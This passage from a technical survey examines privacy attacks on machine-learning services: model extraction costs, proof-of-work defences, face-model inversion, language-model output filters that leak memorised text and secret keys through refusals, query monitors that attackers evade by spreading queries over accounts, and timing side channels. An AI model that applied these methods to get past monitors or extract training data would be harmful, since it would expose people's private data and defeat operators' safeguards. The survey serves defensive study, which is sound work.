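These gaps offer defenders limited reassurance, because many models are easy to learn from ordinary queries, and an attacker who has suitable inputs doesn't need covert learning. The main obstacle is getting those inputs. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) questioned the common assumption that extraction spares attackers the work of both collecting and labelling data, and traced much of the reported success of extraction attacks to data the attackers already had.

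Hooda et al., in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived upper bounds on the detection rate of a common type of monitor, which compares new queries with earlier ones to catch people searching for adversarial examples. They also showed how the detection rate trades off against false positives. Their results concern searches for adversarial examples rather than extraction, but an operator who tightens a similarity threshold faces the same trade-off when defending against either.

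### What an account costs

An attacker who can't avoid the alarm can open more accounts. If the alarm sounds after n queries on each account, an attack of N queries uses up about N/n accounts. At a price of c per account, the monitor's only benefit is to add about c × N/n to the cost of the attack.

The next table applies this to an alarm set at 100 queries. It uses invented prices of $1 for an account that needs only an email address and $50 for one that needs identity documents. The query counts for the linear classifier come from Chandrasekaran and colleagues, and the rest come from *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022).

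| Attack | Queries | Accounts | At $1 each | At $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, suitable images | 100 | 1 | $1 | $50 |
| Linear classifier, labels only | 900 | 9 | $9 | $450 |
| Animal and vehicle classifier, suitable images | 8,000 | 80 | $80 | $4,000 |
| Same classifier, unrelated photographs | 30,000 | 300 | $300 | $15,000 |
| Same classifier, computer-generated images | 20 million | 200,000 | $200,000 | $10 million |

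A single value of n overstates how well the monitor works, because attacks with suitable images may never trigger it. The attacker can also raise n by adding filler queries. PRADA caught the fixed-step attack on the digit model after 120 queries. To send 1,600 useful queries past it, an attacker would need about 14 accounts, or one account and at least 14,274 fillers. The fillers would cost $1.43 at Amazon's price, so if the attacker could make fillers that worked, they would be cheaper than extra accounts costing more than 11 cents each.

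Operators can lower n by making the monitor more sensitive, but this flags more honest customers. They can also look for connections between accounts, because attackers run large networks of them, as a later section describes.

Defenders can fairly answer much of this by saying that a monitor only has to make copying the model more expensive than the alternatives, even if some attackers get through. Suppose a company has 8,000 unlabelled retina scans, and specialists would charge $40,000 to grade them, at $5 each. Sending the scans to a competitor's model at $2 per thousand would cost $16. If the monitor flagged each account after 100 scans, the company would need 80 accounts, and copying would remain cheaper than hiring specialists until each account cost about $500. An operator that requires a signed contract and checks company registrations could plausibly make accounts that expensive,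 but one that accepts any email address could not.

This reply works best against attacks that need many queries, and it does little to protect a logistic regression model that can be copied with 41. It also works only if the monitor raises an alarm, which it may not do when the queries are genuine retina scans.

### Charging for answers in computing time

Dziedzic and colleagues proposed a way to make attacks require more computation without blocking anyone or changing any answers. The customer's computer has to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer, and the puzzle gets harder as the customer's queries reveal more about the model. This technique is called proof of work, and Bitcoin uses a similar puzzle.

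The server sends a piece of text, and the customer's computer has to find an ending that makes the hash of the completed text start with k zeros. A hash function scrambles text into an unpredictable string of bits, so the only practical method is trial and error, which takes 2^k attempts on average. Each extra zero doubles the work, but the server can still check the solution with a single calculation.

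To set k, the server estimates how much each answer reveals, using a method from differential privacy called PATE. The operator trains 50 or 250 "teacher" models on separate parts of the training data, and the teachers vote on each query. The answer reveals little about any one part of the data if nearly all the teachers agree, and more if they are split.

The calculation adds random noise to the votes and considers how likely the noise is to change the winner. With two leading classes, this probability is

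½ × erfc(lead/(2σ))

where "lead" is the winner's margin in votes, σ is the amount of noise, and erfc is a standard function that falls quickly towards zero. With σ = 10, a lead of 100 votes gives a probability of less than one in a trillion. A lead of 10 votes gives 24%. A clear photograph of a 7 will usually produce a large lead on a digit model, while a photograph of a dog may split the vote.

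The server adds up the costs for each account and subtracts the total it expects from an honest customer after the same number of queries. The puzzle time is proportional to 1.0075^x, where x is the difference. The team chose this rate so that an honest customer's total time would at most double.

The table shows how many times longer the queries took with the defence than without it.

| Who is asking | Digits | House numbers | Animals and vehicles |
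|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 1.1 | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| Attacker with suitable images | 1.1 | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| Attacker who alters a few real images | 1.2 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Attacker with unrelated images (Knockoff Nets) | 289 | 40 | 161 |
| Attacker who generates every image | 19 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

The defence greatly slowed Knockoff Nets and barely affected honest customers. But it slowed the attacker who had suitable images no more than it slowed the honest customer, and that attacker made the most accurate copies of all three models, with accuracies of 99.5%, 97.2% and 91.7%. Dziedzic and colleagues note that such images might be hard to collect.

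The large multiples also apply to attacks that were short to begin with. On the digit model, 10,000 Knockoff Nets queries took 74 seconds without the defence and just under six hours with it. If a rented processor costs 10 cents an hour, the puzzles add about 60 cents to the attack. The slowest attack in the table, which used generated images against the animal and vehicle model, went from under four days to 34 days and would cost about $80 at the same rate. An operator could set harder puzzles, but honest customers would have to solve harder ones too.

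Using several accounts weakens the defence further, because each new account starts with no query history. Under the formula, an excess of 1,000 in one account multiplies the puzzle time by about 1,760. Spread evenly over ten accounts, the same excess multiplies it by only 2.1 in each. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that the attacker still has to solve puzzles on every account, and suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately so that splitting queries across accounts saves no work. They left building and testing this version to future work.

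They also tested an attacker who knows how long the server will make each query take and sends the quickest ones. This made little difference when the attacker had suitable images, since they all took about the same time. The times varied more for unrelated photographs. In an appendix, the team estimated leakage another way, by comparing each query with the most similar training examples. On the house-number model, the informed attacker then spent about four minutes on 25,000 queries, no longer than an honest customer would, and made a copy that was 88.3% accurate. An attacker who chose photographs at random made a copy that was 92.5% accurate, but the queries took nearly three days.

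The honest customers in these tests sent random images of the kind the model was trained on. An honest clinic with an unusual scanner could send images that split the teachers' votes as often as an attacker's do, so it would have to solve harder and harder puzzles. It would still get correct answers after solving them, which Adaptive Misinformation doesn't guarantee.

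## Model inversion, training-data extraction and response filters, 2020 to 2026

Most of the attackers described so far wanted a copy of the model, whereas model inversion targets the people in the training data. Its queries used to be easy to recognise. Most queries in the 2015 face search looked nothing like a photograph, so a service could have refused them by filtering out images unlike its training data. Since 2020, researchers have found ways to run the search using only realistic faces.

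### Searching among realistic faces

A 64 × 64 pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and almost every combination of them looks like static. A search that can change any pixel may therefore raise the model's confidence without producing anything a person would recognise. *MIRROR* (An, Tao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an earlier inversion method, which produced what looked like random noise at its default settings and overlapping faces with misplaced eyes after tuning.

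The newer attacks use a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network, the generator, turns a short list of numbers into an image, and a second network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The two train against each other until the generator's images are convincing. An attacker can train a generator on public photographs of faces, or download one, and then search over the list of numbers instead of the pixels. In GMI, an attack from 2020, the list had about 100 numbers. Changing the numbers produces a different image, which usually still looks like a face.

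GMI needed the target model's parameters. MIRROR can also work with queries alone, as follows:

1. The attacker generates many random faces, sends them to the service, and keeps those that receive the highest confidence for the target's name.
2. The attacker combines pairs of these faces by taking some numbers from each, favouring the faces with higher confidence, and then randomly alters a few of the numbers.
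3. If a number has become extreme, the attacker moves it back into the range that is typical of ordinary faces. This keeps the images realistic.
4. The attacker sends the new faces to the service and repeats the process until the confidence is high enough.

Every query is a well-formed image of a plausible person, so it passes a format check and would probably also pass a check for resemblance to a face recogniser's training data.

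An and colleagues tried the attack on two commercial services, Microsoft's Azure and Clarifai. They uploaded photographs of eight people, then used the services' outputs to reconstruct the faces. Both services matched every reconstruction to the right name. This is weak evidence by itself, because the attack searches for images that the service will match to the target. The team therefore also tested the reconstructions on a different model. That model's first choice was correct for 37.5% of the faces from each service, and its top five choices included the right name for 87.5% of the Clarifai faces. The Azure attack took about 2,000 queries, and the team noticed no sign that the service had detected it.

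### Reconstructing a face from names alone

MIRROR relies on confidence values, which a service can round or withhold. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, showed that an attacker can invert a model without them.

The attacker generates random faces until the service gives one of them the target's name. This face is usually a poor likeness, close to the boundary where the model would switch to another name. The attacker then moves away from the boundary, on the theory that the most typical face for that name lies in the middle of the region. To find the way, the attacker tests 32 points at the same distance from the current one and calculates

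direction = (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_N u_N)/N

where N is the number of points tested and uₙ is the direction of the nth point. The value of φₙ is 0 if the service returns the target's name for that point and −1 if it returns another name.

Suppose the generator used only two numbers, so that each face was a point on a map, and the attacker tested one point in each of the four compass directions. If only the eastern point, (1, 0), gets another name, the formula gives (−0.25, 0), and the attacker moves west. Once all four points get the target's name, the attacker tests points 30% farther out. The search ends when the attacker can't find a larger circle that fits inside the region where faces get the target's name.

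Faces further from the boundary were better likenesses. A face counted as successful if a separate, highly accurate classifier recognised the target. On a model trained on celebrity photographs, 23% of the attack's faces were successful when it first reached a distance of 2. The attack reached a distance of 12.55 for 71% of the targets, and 80% of those faces were successful.

Kahla and colleagues succeeded for 76%, 66% and 36% of the targets in three photograph collections. They needed 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person.

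Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, compared this attack with their own, which uses confidence values. Their attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Over 40,000 rounds of training, the program proposes faces and receives a reward that rises with the model's confidence in the target's name. The largest part of the reward depends on how far this confidence exceeds the model's confidence in any other name.

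The team attacked three face recognisers, each trained on photographs of the same 1,000 celebrities. The last column shows results for the best existing attack with full access to the model's parameters.

| Design of the recogniser | Label only | MIRROR, with confidence | Reinforcement learning, with confidence | With parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 58.1% | 41.3% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.9% | 57.0% | 80.4% | 76.5% |
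| Face.evoLVe | 72.1% | 53.0% | 79.3% | 74.1% |

These rates are for favourable conditions, because the generator learned from photographs of other people in the same celebrity collection. When Han and colleagues trained it on another collection, success on the third recogniser fell to 43% with reinforcement learning and 41% with labels alone.

The label-only results weaken the case for rounding confidence values. Rounding stopped the 2015 face search, but the label-only attack doesn't use confidence values, so neither rounding nor withholding them affects it. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2022), who describe another such attack in *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, note that model owners hide confidence values specifically to prevent inversion. In the table, an attacker restricted to labels did only 7 to 8 percentage points worse than the best attacker with confidence values. Rounding still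 makes some simple models harder to copy, but it does little to protect the people in the training data.

Returning only labels does make the attack harder to start, because the search can't begin until a random face receives the target's name. Han and colleagues point out that there is no limit on how many queries this can take. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, sent 20,000 generated faces to a model that recognises 8,631 people, and the model never returned 66% of the names. Starting should be much easier against a model that recognises a company's 50 employees.

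### Fewer queries for each face

Li and colleagues reduced the number of queries by combining inversion with extraction. The attacker sends 2,500 generated faces to the service and trains a rough copy on the confidence values it returns. The attacker then uses the copy to search for the target's face, which takes no further queries, and starts a final search of 1,000 queries on the service from that result.

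The query counts in the next table come from Li and colleagues, except those for the label-only attack. Li and colleagues report that face-recognition services charge at least $1 per thousand queries.

| Attack | Queries for one person | Queries for ten people | Cost for one person | Time for one person at one query a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 120,000 | 300,000 | $120 | 83 days |
| Reinforcement learning | 80,000 | 800,000 | $80 | 56 days |
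| Label only | 10,000–16,000 | 100,000–160,000 | $10–16 | 7–11 days |
| Rough copy, then search | 3,500 | 12,500 | $3.50 | 2.4 days |

The query count for MIRROR is probably too high, since the MIRROR paper puts it below 100,000 and reports far fewer on Azure. In one set of tests on the model with 8,631 people, the attack that needed the fewest queries succeeded for 69% or 74% of targets, depending on the design of the rough copy, compared with 63% for reinforcement learning and 45% for MIRROR.

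A strict rate limit would have made model inversion impractical for most attackers in 2015. Now it delays an attacker reconstructing one face by a few days, and the attacker can shorten that delay by using several accounts.

### What a monitor might notice

Almost all the evidence on detecting attacks comes from extraction. PRADA, VarDetect and D-ADD were tested against attackers trying to copy a model, and their published detection rates don't cover inversion. In their 2026 survey, Wang and Luan list the detection of "inversion-like queries" among the defences operators can add after deployment. The methods they describe analyse numerical summaries of the queries and the consistency of a user's behaviour.

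Li and colleagues believe a provider could easily detect an inversion attack, because the search for one person produces many similar faces. They gave this as a reason to use fewer queries but did not measure how easily the attack could be detected. OWASP's advice relies on the same pattern and on rising model confidence. An operator can check for both even if the service returns only names, because the model still calculates the confidence internally.

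But honest customers of a face recogniser can produce the same pattern. A camera at an office door may send dozens of nearly identical pictures of an employee every morning, and the model's confidence may rise as she walks towards the camera. PRADA had this problem with cars that photographed the same road sign repeatedly. A convincing test of an inversion monitor would need to include such cameras among the honest customers and report how many the monitor flagged.

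Some inversion attacks don't produce the pattern. In *Unstoppable Attack* (2023), the attacker has the target model label a public collection of images, then trains a diffusion model, another type of image generator, to produce images that match a given label. After that, reconstructing a face takes no further queries. The attacker can choose all the images in advance and send them in random order, as in Knockoff Nets, so a monitor has no search to detect. It can only check whether the images resemble the training data, and a public collection of faces may resemble it closely.

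*Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes changing the model's answers instead of monitoring queries. The defence prevents an attacker from using a released prediction to distinguish an input from others in its neighbourhood. This hides the effects of small input changes, which inversion searches rely on. An attacker could make larger changes to the input, so the protection should depend on the neighbourhood's size.

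### Blocking text that a language model has memorised

In an inversion attack on a face recognition model, the attacker reconstructs a face from thousands of returned names or scores. No single response contains the face, so a response filter has nothing obvious to block. A language model can return a memorised passage directly, and a filter can compare that passage with the training data.

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that an odd request could make OpenAI's ChatGPT stop responding normally and output passages of its training text. OpenAI later made the chatbot refuse such requests. This rule is easy to apply and does little harm to honest users, who rarely need to make these requests. But it blocks only one way of extracting the memorised text, which remains in the model.

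An output filter can work whatever the request was. In one design, memorisation-free decoding by Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, the system checks each token (a word or part of a word) before adding it to the output. If the token would complete a run of k tokens that appears in the training data, the system uses the most likely token that wouldn't. To make the check fast, it stores the training data's k-token runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that occasionally reports a false match but never misses a real one.

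Suppose the training data includes an email that says "The alarm code for the east gate is 4471", and the filter blocks any run of nine words from the training data. The model can write the first eight words, but the filter will stop it from adding "4471".

The filter won't stop the model from writing "4-4-7-1" or "four four seven one", because neither is an exact match. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito et al., 2023) describes how such a filter lets through text that is nearly identical to the training data. An operator can also block approximate matches, but the filter will then interrupt more text that only happens to resemble the training data.

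### What a refusal reveals

The filter can also leak information that the model would have kept to itself. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, sets out the argument in three steps:

- The filter never lets the system output a run of k tokens from the training data. If the system does output a certain run, that run wasn't in the training data.
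- If the system fails to output the run, there are two possible explanations. Either the filter blocked it, or the model was unlikely to write it anyway.
- An attacker can nearly rule out the second explanation by making the run the obvious thing to write. If the system still avoids it, the filter must have blocked it, so the run was almost certainly in the training data.

In the alarm example, the attacker knows the first eight words and wants the code. The attacker picks a guess, such as 1234, and writes a prompt that repeats "The alarm code for the east gate is 1234" many times but stops just before the final number. Language models are good at continuing a pattern, so the model writes 1234, and the attacker can rule out that guess.

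When the attacker tries 4471 in the same way, the model again starts to continue the pattern, but the filter blocks the number and the system writes something else. The missing number reveals the code to the attacker, even if the system displays no warning. At one query a minute, trying all 10,000 four-digit codes takes at most a week. The attack works even if the model hasn't memorised the email, because the prompt supplies the text and the filter confirms it.

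The attack is even simpler if users can switch the filter off, as they could with GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot. The attacker finds a prompt for which the unfiltered model writes the text in question, then turns the filter on and repeats the prompt. With an exact filter, a different answer means the text was in the training data.

Debenedetti and colleagues used this method to work out when GitHub had last collected Copilot's training data. They took dated changes to the code of tqdm, an open-source library, and tested whether Copilot would reproduce each one with the filter on. It reproduced all the changes made after October 2021, so those were not in the training data. It also reproduced a few older ones. The team concluded that GitHub had probably last collected data in October 2021, which was also the cut-off for other OpenAI models of the time. The experiment harmed nobody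 because the code was already public. The method worked on a commercial filter even though the team didn't know its design.

### Recovering secret keys through the filter

In a second experiment, the team recovered whole documents. They used three versions of GPT-Neo, a public language model, and built a filter that blocked every 20-token sequence in the model's training data. They then added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the filter's list. The models had never seen the keys, so anything the attacker learned about them had to come from the filter.

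The attacker began with the standard header of such a key and tested every possible next token to see which one the filter blocked. The test was over 99.9% accurate for each token, but there were more than 10,000 candidates at each step, so an error rate of 0.1% could leave about ten wrong ones. The attacker followed each remaining candidate in turn, starting with the tokens most common in random data of this type. After a wrong choice, the filter soon blocked none of the next tokens, and the attacker went back and tried another candidate.

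| Version of GPT-Neo | Keys recovered | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 90.3% | 376,000 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 89.8% | 344,000 |

The filter made it possible to guess a random 512-character key, which would otherwise be hopeless, because it confirmed the key one small piece at a time. A password check can similarly leak a password letter by letter through its response time.

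The experiment was a simulation because GPT-Neo has no such filter. A query monitor could plausibly detect the attack, since 340,000 queries would take nearly eight months at one a minute, and every prompt would repeat the same passage many times with a different ending. The shorter search for the alarm code would be harder to catch, and checking a single sentence might take only a few queries.

### What a query monitor reveals about other customers

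Monitors can leak in a similar way if they compare queries from different customers. Debenedetti and colleagues studied a monitor that protects image classifiers against people searching for adversarial examples. It stores a fingerprint of every image anyone submits and rejects a new image if it closely resembles an earlier one.

An attacker can therefore submit an image to find out whether someone else has already submitted it. The team tested this with 1,000 images they had already sent to the classifier and 1,000 they had not, and correctly identified which group each image was in.

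The attacker needs a copy or near-copy of the image, which limits the harm. But an insurance company with an applicant's scan could find out whether a clinic had submitted the same scan to a cancer-screening service. Without the monitor, the service's answers would reveal nothing about other customers' queries.

Debenedetti and colleagues argue, without having tested it, that extraction monitors using a shared log would have the same weakness. The operator therefore has to choose between a monitor that misses attacks spread over many accounts, as PRADA did, and one that lets customers learn about each other. They suggest that a monitor could wait for a randomly chosen number of similar queries before reacting, so that one rejection would reveal less. They did not test this either, and it would give attackers more queries before the alarm.

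### Changing the training instead

If a model hasn't memorised anything sensitive, it matters less what its filters miss. One common precaution is deduplication, which removes repeated passages or images from the training data because models are much more likely to memorise them.

Deduplication creates a side channel for attackers who can add material to the training data. To find out whether a certain photograph is in the training set, an attacker contributes a copy of it with a wrong label. If the original is there, a system that deletes all duplicates will remove both, and the model won't learn the wrong label. Otherwise, the copy stays in and the model learns the wrong label. In tests on small photographs, Debenedetti and colleagues identified 98% of the images in the training set, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. The best earlier attack they tested found 6% when the operator had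 not deduplicated the data. They still recommend deduplication, because leaving duplicates in poses greater privacy risks.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less any one record can affect the model. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how much each training example can change the model at each step, then adds random noise.

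The guarantee also limits membership inference, because an attacker's true positive rate can't exceed e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and negligible δ, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of the training records. This limit holds however many queries the attacker sends and however ordinary they look, so the operator doesn't have to recognise an attack.

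The main drawback of differential privacy is lost accuracy, as in the warfarin study. Wang and Luan say this loss is common, and Kahla and colleagues describe it as significant.

The guarantee also covers only the training step. A filter that blocks training text uses the original data directly, so noise added during training does not hide what the filter's refusals reveal. An operator who trains with a strong guarantee may need the filter less and could consider removing it.

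Deduplication can undermine the guarantee too, because one person's record can determine whether the system deletes many others. Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-copies of one image, deduplicated the data, and trained models with DP-SGD. They then used a membership attack to calculate a lower bound on the whole system's real ε.

| ε according to the usual calculation | Real ε of the whole system |
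|---|---|
| 1 | at least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | at least 17 |
| 3 | at least 22 |

ε is an exponent, so these differences are large. With ε = 1, one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 2.7, again ignoring δ. With ε = 7.5, the maximum factor is about 1,800, which puts practically no limit on a membership attack.

Differential privacy is also a poor defence against model inversion. An and colleagues attacked a face recogniser trained with DP-SGD, and it accepted all of their reconstructions. A second model of the same design, trained normally, recognised 70% of them, and a model of a different design recognised all of them. An and colleagues explain that differential privacy hides whether a particular sample was in the training data, whereas inversion produces a representative image of a class. If a recogniser is trained on 300 photographs of an employee, removing one will hardly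 change the model, but it will still encode her appearance. To protect her completely, the operator would have to treat all 300 photographs as one record, but a model that barely changed when they were all removed could hardly recognise her.

Other training methods target inversion more directly, for example by limiting how much information about the input reaches the model's output. Li and colleagues tested four such methods, each at two settings, on a face recogniser. The methods lowered its accuracy by between 0.65 and 3.7 percentage points. Against these defences, attackers who could only send queries succeeded for 6% to 31% of the targets with Li and colleagues' own attack, 4% to 18% with a reinforcement-learning attack, and 2% to 12% with the MIRROR attack. An attacker with the model's parameters succeeded for 35% to 94%. These methods therefore offer useful protection against query-only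 attacks with little loss of accuracy, but they protect much less if someone obtains the model itself.

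## Timing side channels, 2018 to 2026

The time a model takes to answer can depend on what was in its training data, how it is built or what a customer typed. Timing can therefore reveal information even when the operator rounds confidence values, withholds scores and filters text. The attacker may be a customer timing the answers to their own queries or an eavesdropper timing the answers to somebody else's.

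### Words that a redaction service has seen before

Named-entity recognition means finding and labelling names, places and other chosen items in a text. A company might use it to black out confidential details before sharing documents. The service's operator often trains a public model further on private documents so that it learns to spot things like patient numbers and passwords, which means the training data contains the kind of secret the service should hide.

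Ali, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) showed that response times can reveal which words were in a model's training documents (*Unintended Memorization and Timing Attacks in Named Entity Recognition Models*). They studied spaCy, a free library for processing text. Before spaCy labels a word, it extracts four features: the first character, the last three characters, a lower-case version, and a "shape" in which X stands for a capital letter, x for a small letter and d for a digit. For the password Kq7!vRt, these are K, vRt, kq7!vrt and Xxd!xXx.

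The software looks up each feature in a table called the vocabulary and adds any that are missing, which takes time. Training puts the features of every training word into the table, so spaCy processes those words faster afterwards. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker draws up a list of candidate words, such as passwords from an old leak.
2. The attacker sends each candidate as a one-word query, with no sentence around it.
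3. The attacker records the time between sending the query and receiving the answer, and ignores the answer itself.
4. The attacker picks a threshold and concludes that any word with a faster response was in the training data.

One model took an average of 2.08 milliseconds (ms) to process passwords from its training data and 2.44 ms to process other passwords. A threshold halfway between these averages would be 2.26 ms.

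Ali and colleagues tested two of spaCy's ready-made pipelines, which process text through a series of components. One represents words with a small convolutional network, and the other uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. They attacked each pipeline as published, and again after training it on 2,000 randomly generated passwords. They queried the retrained versions with those passwords and 2,000 new ones, alternating between the two groups so that changes in the computer's workload would affect both equally.

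They measured success by the AUC, here the chance that a random word from outside the training data takes longer than a random word from inside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The lowest AUC across the four models was 0.9923. Another attack in the same paper, which used confidence values, reached 0.6 to 0.8 on details from medical records.

The tests on the published pipelines compared vocabulary entries with random passwords, and these two groups differ in more ways than membership. The retrained pipelines provide better evidence because both groups of passwords came from the same generator.

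The leak persisted on the second query, even though the new word's features were in the vocabulary by then. The AUC was still 0.82 for one model and at least 0.99 for the other three. The team concluded that other components, which don't update themselves, must also process unfamiliar words more slowly.

Real names would probably leak less than random passwords. For the surname Smithson, the vocabulary is likely to have the prefix S, the suffix son and the shape Xxxxx already, so spaCy would only need to add the lower-case form. A remote attacker would also have to detect a gap of about a third of a millisecond despite irregular network delays.

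### Networks that stop early

Some neural networks save time by stopping early on easy inputs. A multi-exit network has small classifiers at several depths and returns the first answer whose confidence is above a threshold, such as 0.9. Models tend to be more confident about their training data, so training records tend to exit early.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, tested whether an attacker could use response times to tell which exit a query took. The attacker times many queries and sorts the times into clusters. The number of clusters gives the number of exits, and a query's cluster shows which exit it took. After averaging ten measurements per image, the attacker identified the right exit almost every time on a lightly loaded server. When four models shared each processor, average accuracy ranged from 71% to nearly 100%, depending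 on the model and the images.

An attacker can't tell from the exit alone whether a record was in the training data, because an easy new photograph can also take an early exit. The attacker therefore combines the exit with an ordinary membership inference attack. On a model that sorts images into 100 classes, knowing the exit raised the attack's accuracy from 68.0% to 76.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues gave the attacker the exit directly in that test, but got very similar results when the attacker inferred it from timing.

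Multi-exit networks can look safer than they are if an operator tests them only with older attacks. On another model for the same images, an attack that used confidence values was right 87% of the time against the ordinary network but averaged only 59% against multi-exit versions. An attacker can recover some of the lost information from timing.

An attacker who can run a program on the operator's computer can measure much smaller timing differences. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) examines a unit in Intel server processors that speeds up neural network calculations. The processor powers the unit down in stages when it is idle, and waking it can take up to 20,000 clock cycles, or about 7 microseconds at 3 GHz. The attacker's program shares a processor core with the model and times its own use of the unit. A long delay means the model hasn't used the unit recently, which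 can indicate an early exit.

On a transformer with early exits, this attack correctly identified 78% of training records and 84% of other records, so its false positive rate was 16%. If 1% of the records an attacker tried were in the training data, only about 5% of the flagged records would be training records. The attacker also needs to share a core with the model, and a customer who can only send queries over a network cannot do this.

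Some models without early exits also leak their confidence through timing. An object detector, for example, draws many overlapping boxes around possible objects, then merges those that seem to show the same object. When the detector is more confident, it tends to produce more boxes above its threshold, which take longer to merge. Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, found this in YOLOv3, a widely used detector, and could measure it over a web connection. They report using the timing alone for dataset inference, which is related to membership inference but concerns a body of data instead of one record.

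### How many measurements an attacker needs

Random delays average out, so an attacker who can't measure a small gap accurately can measure it many times. Suppose the attacker compares a candidate word with a word that was definitely not in the training data. The number of measurements needed for each is

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)²/Δ²

where Δ is the true gap in average response time and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The values of z₁ and z₂ set the error rates. With z₁ = 1.64, the test has a false positive rate of 5%, and with z₂ = 1.28, it detects a real gap 90% of the time.

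For a gap of 1 ms under 20 ms of noise, the attacker needs n = 2 × 20² × (1.64 + 1.28)²/1² ≈ 6,800 measurements in each group. The table uses the same formula and noise level for other gaps.

| Gap | Measurements per group | Time for both groups at one query a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 ms (spaCy) | 52,600 | 73 days |
| 1 ms | 6,800 | 9.5 days |
| 3 ms | 760 | 25 hours |
| 11 ms | 57 | 1.9 hours |
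| 100 ms | 1 | 2 minutes |

The 3 ms and 11 ms rows show the smallest and largest gaps between neighbouring exits in Li and colleagues' calculation. Their formula leaves out z₂ and uses z₁ = 1.96, which gives about 340 measurements for the 3 ms gap. An attacker who took only that many would miss the gap about half the time.

The spaCy figure shows how much the attack depends on precise timing. If the response times in Ali and colleagues' tests followed bell curves, an AUC of 0.99 with a gap of 0.36 ms would mean the noise was only about 0.1 ms. With 20 ms of noise, the AUC from a single query would be about 0.505, barely better than guessing. Testing 10,000 passwords at 52,600 measurements each would take more than 500 million queries. At a false positive rate of 5%, the test would also wrongly flag about 500 passwords.

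Rate limits therefore work better against this kind of remote attack than against the theft of a simple model. But the formula assumes independent errors. Heavy traffic can slow thousands of measurements at once, which is why Ali and colleagues alternated between the two groups. Li and colleagues simulated network noise with a bell curve, so their results don't show how well an attack would work over a real connection.

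An attacker can also make the gap larger. Biton and colleagues copied the same object into one image many times, so that the detector had more boxes to merge. The correlation between merging time and the number of boxes rose from 0.83 for a single object to 0.90 for a 7 × 7 grid. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so making the gap ten times as large cuts the number of measurements by a factor of 100.

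### The design of a model and the content of a query

Timing can also help someone who wants to copy a model. In many networks, each layer runs only after the one before it finishes, so a deeper network takes longer to answer. In 2018, Vasisht Duddu and co-authors used response times to infer a network's depth, which left fewer designs to try when they searched for a good substitute architecture. Depth doesn't reveal the model's weights, so the attacker still has to train the copy on answers from the service.

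Other leaks reveal something about a customer's input. *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2022) traced one to PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks. Image classifiers often use a step called max pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small patch of data. A program can do this by going through the numbers and updating a record whenever it finds a larger one. It makes four updates for a patch containing 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order, but only one if the order is reversed.

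Images of different classes tend to produce different patterns of numbers, so they can take slightly different times to process. An attacker who can time someone else's query could use this to infer whether the image showed a cat or a lorry, for example. In a medical service, the class might be a diagnosis. Shukla and colleagues reported the problem to Meta, which develops PyTorch, and Meta acknowledged it. A peer-reviewed version, *Whispering MLaaS* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2023), followed the next year.

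Shukla and colleagues also used the leak for membership inference on models trained with differential privacy, and concluded that such models are still vulnerable. Kalyanapu and colleagues similarly say that differential privacy doesn't stop their attack. However, the differential privacy guarantee covers anything calculated from the trained model, including its running time if that time depends only on the model and the query. In that case, a timing attack can't exceed the limit on true positives given in the previous section, but it may get closer to the limit than an attack that uses only labels. This matters if the operator chose a large ε.

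The guarantee would not cover spaCy's vocabulary table. The software copies features into the table directly from the training text, so adding noise while training the neural network does not change it.

In *FedLeaks*, Akinsanya and Brennan (2026) point out that not all networks that adapt their running time to the input are vulnerable, and that an attacker's success depends on how much the particular network leaks. They consider an attacker who takes part in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, and uses this position to create a timing leak. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) also concerns deliberate interference, in this case with a multi-exit network's choice of exit.

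### Prompts in encrypted traffic

The timing attacks on language-model services mostly expose users' prompts and the replies, not training data. The attacker may be an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network. Encryption hides the text from them, but they can see when each packet of data arrives and how large it is.

One source of leaks is speculative decoding, which makes a large model respond faster. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The large model accepts the draft up to the first token it rejects, replaces that token with its own, and the small model starts again. If someone asks for the numbers from 1 to 50, the reply comes in quick bursts because the drafts are nearly always right. The reply is slower for 50 random numbers because the large model rejects more of the drafts.

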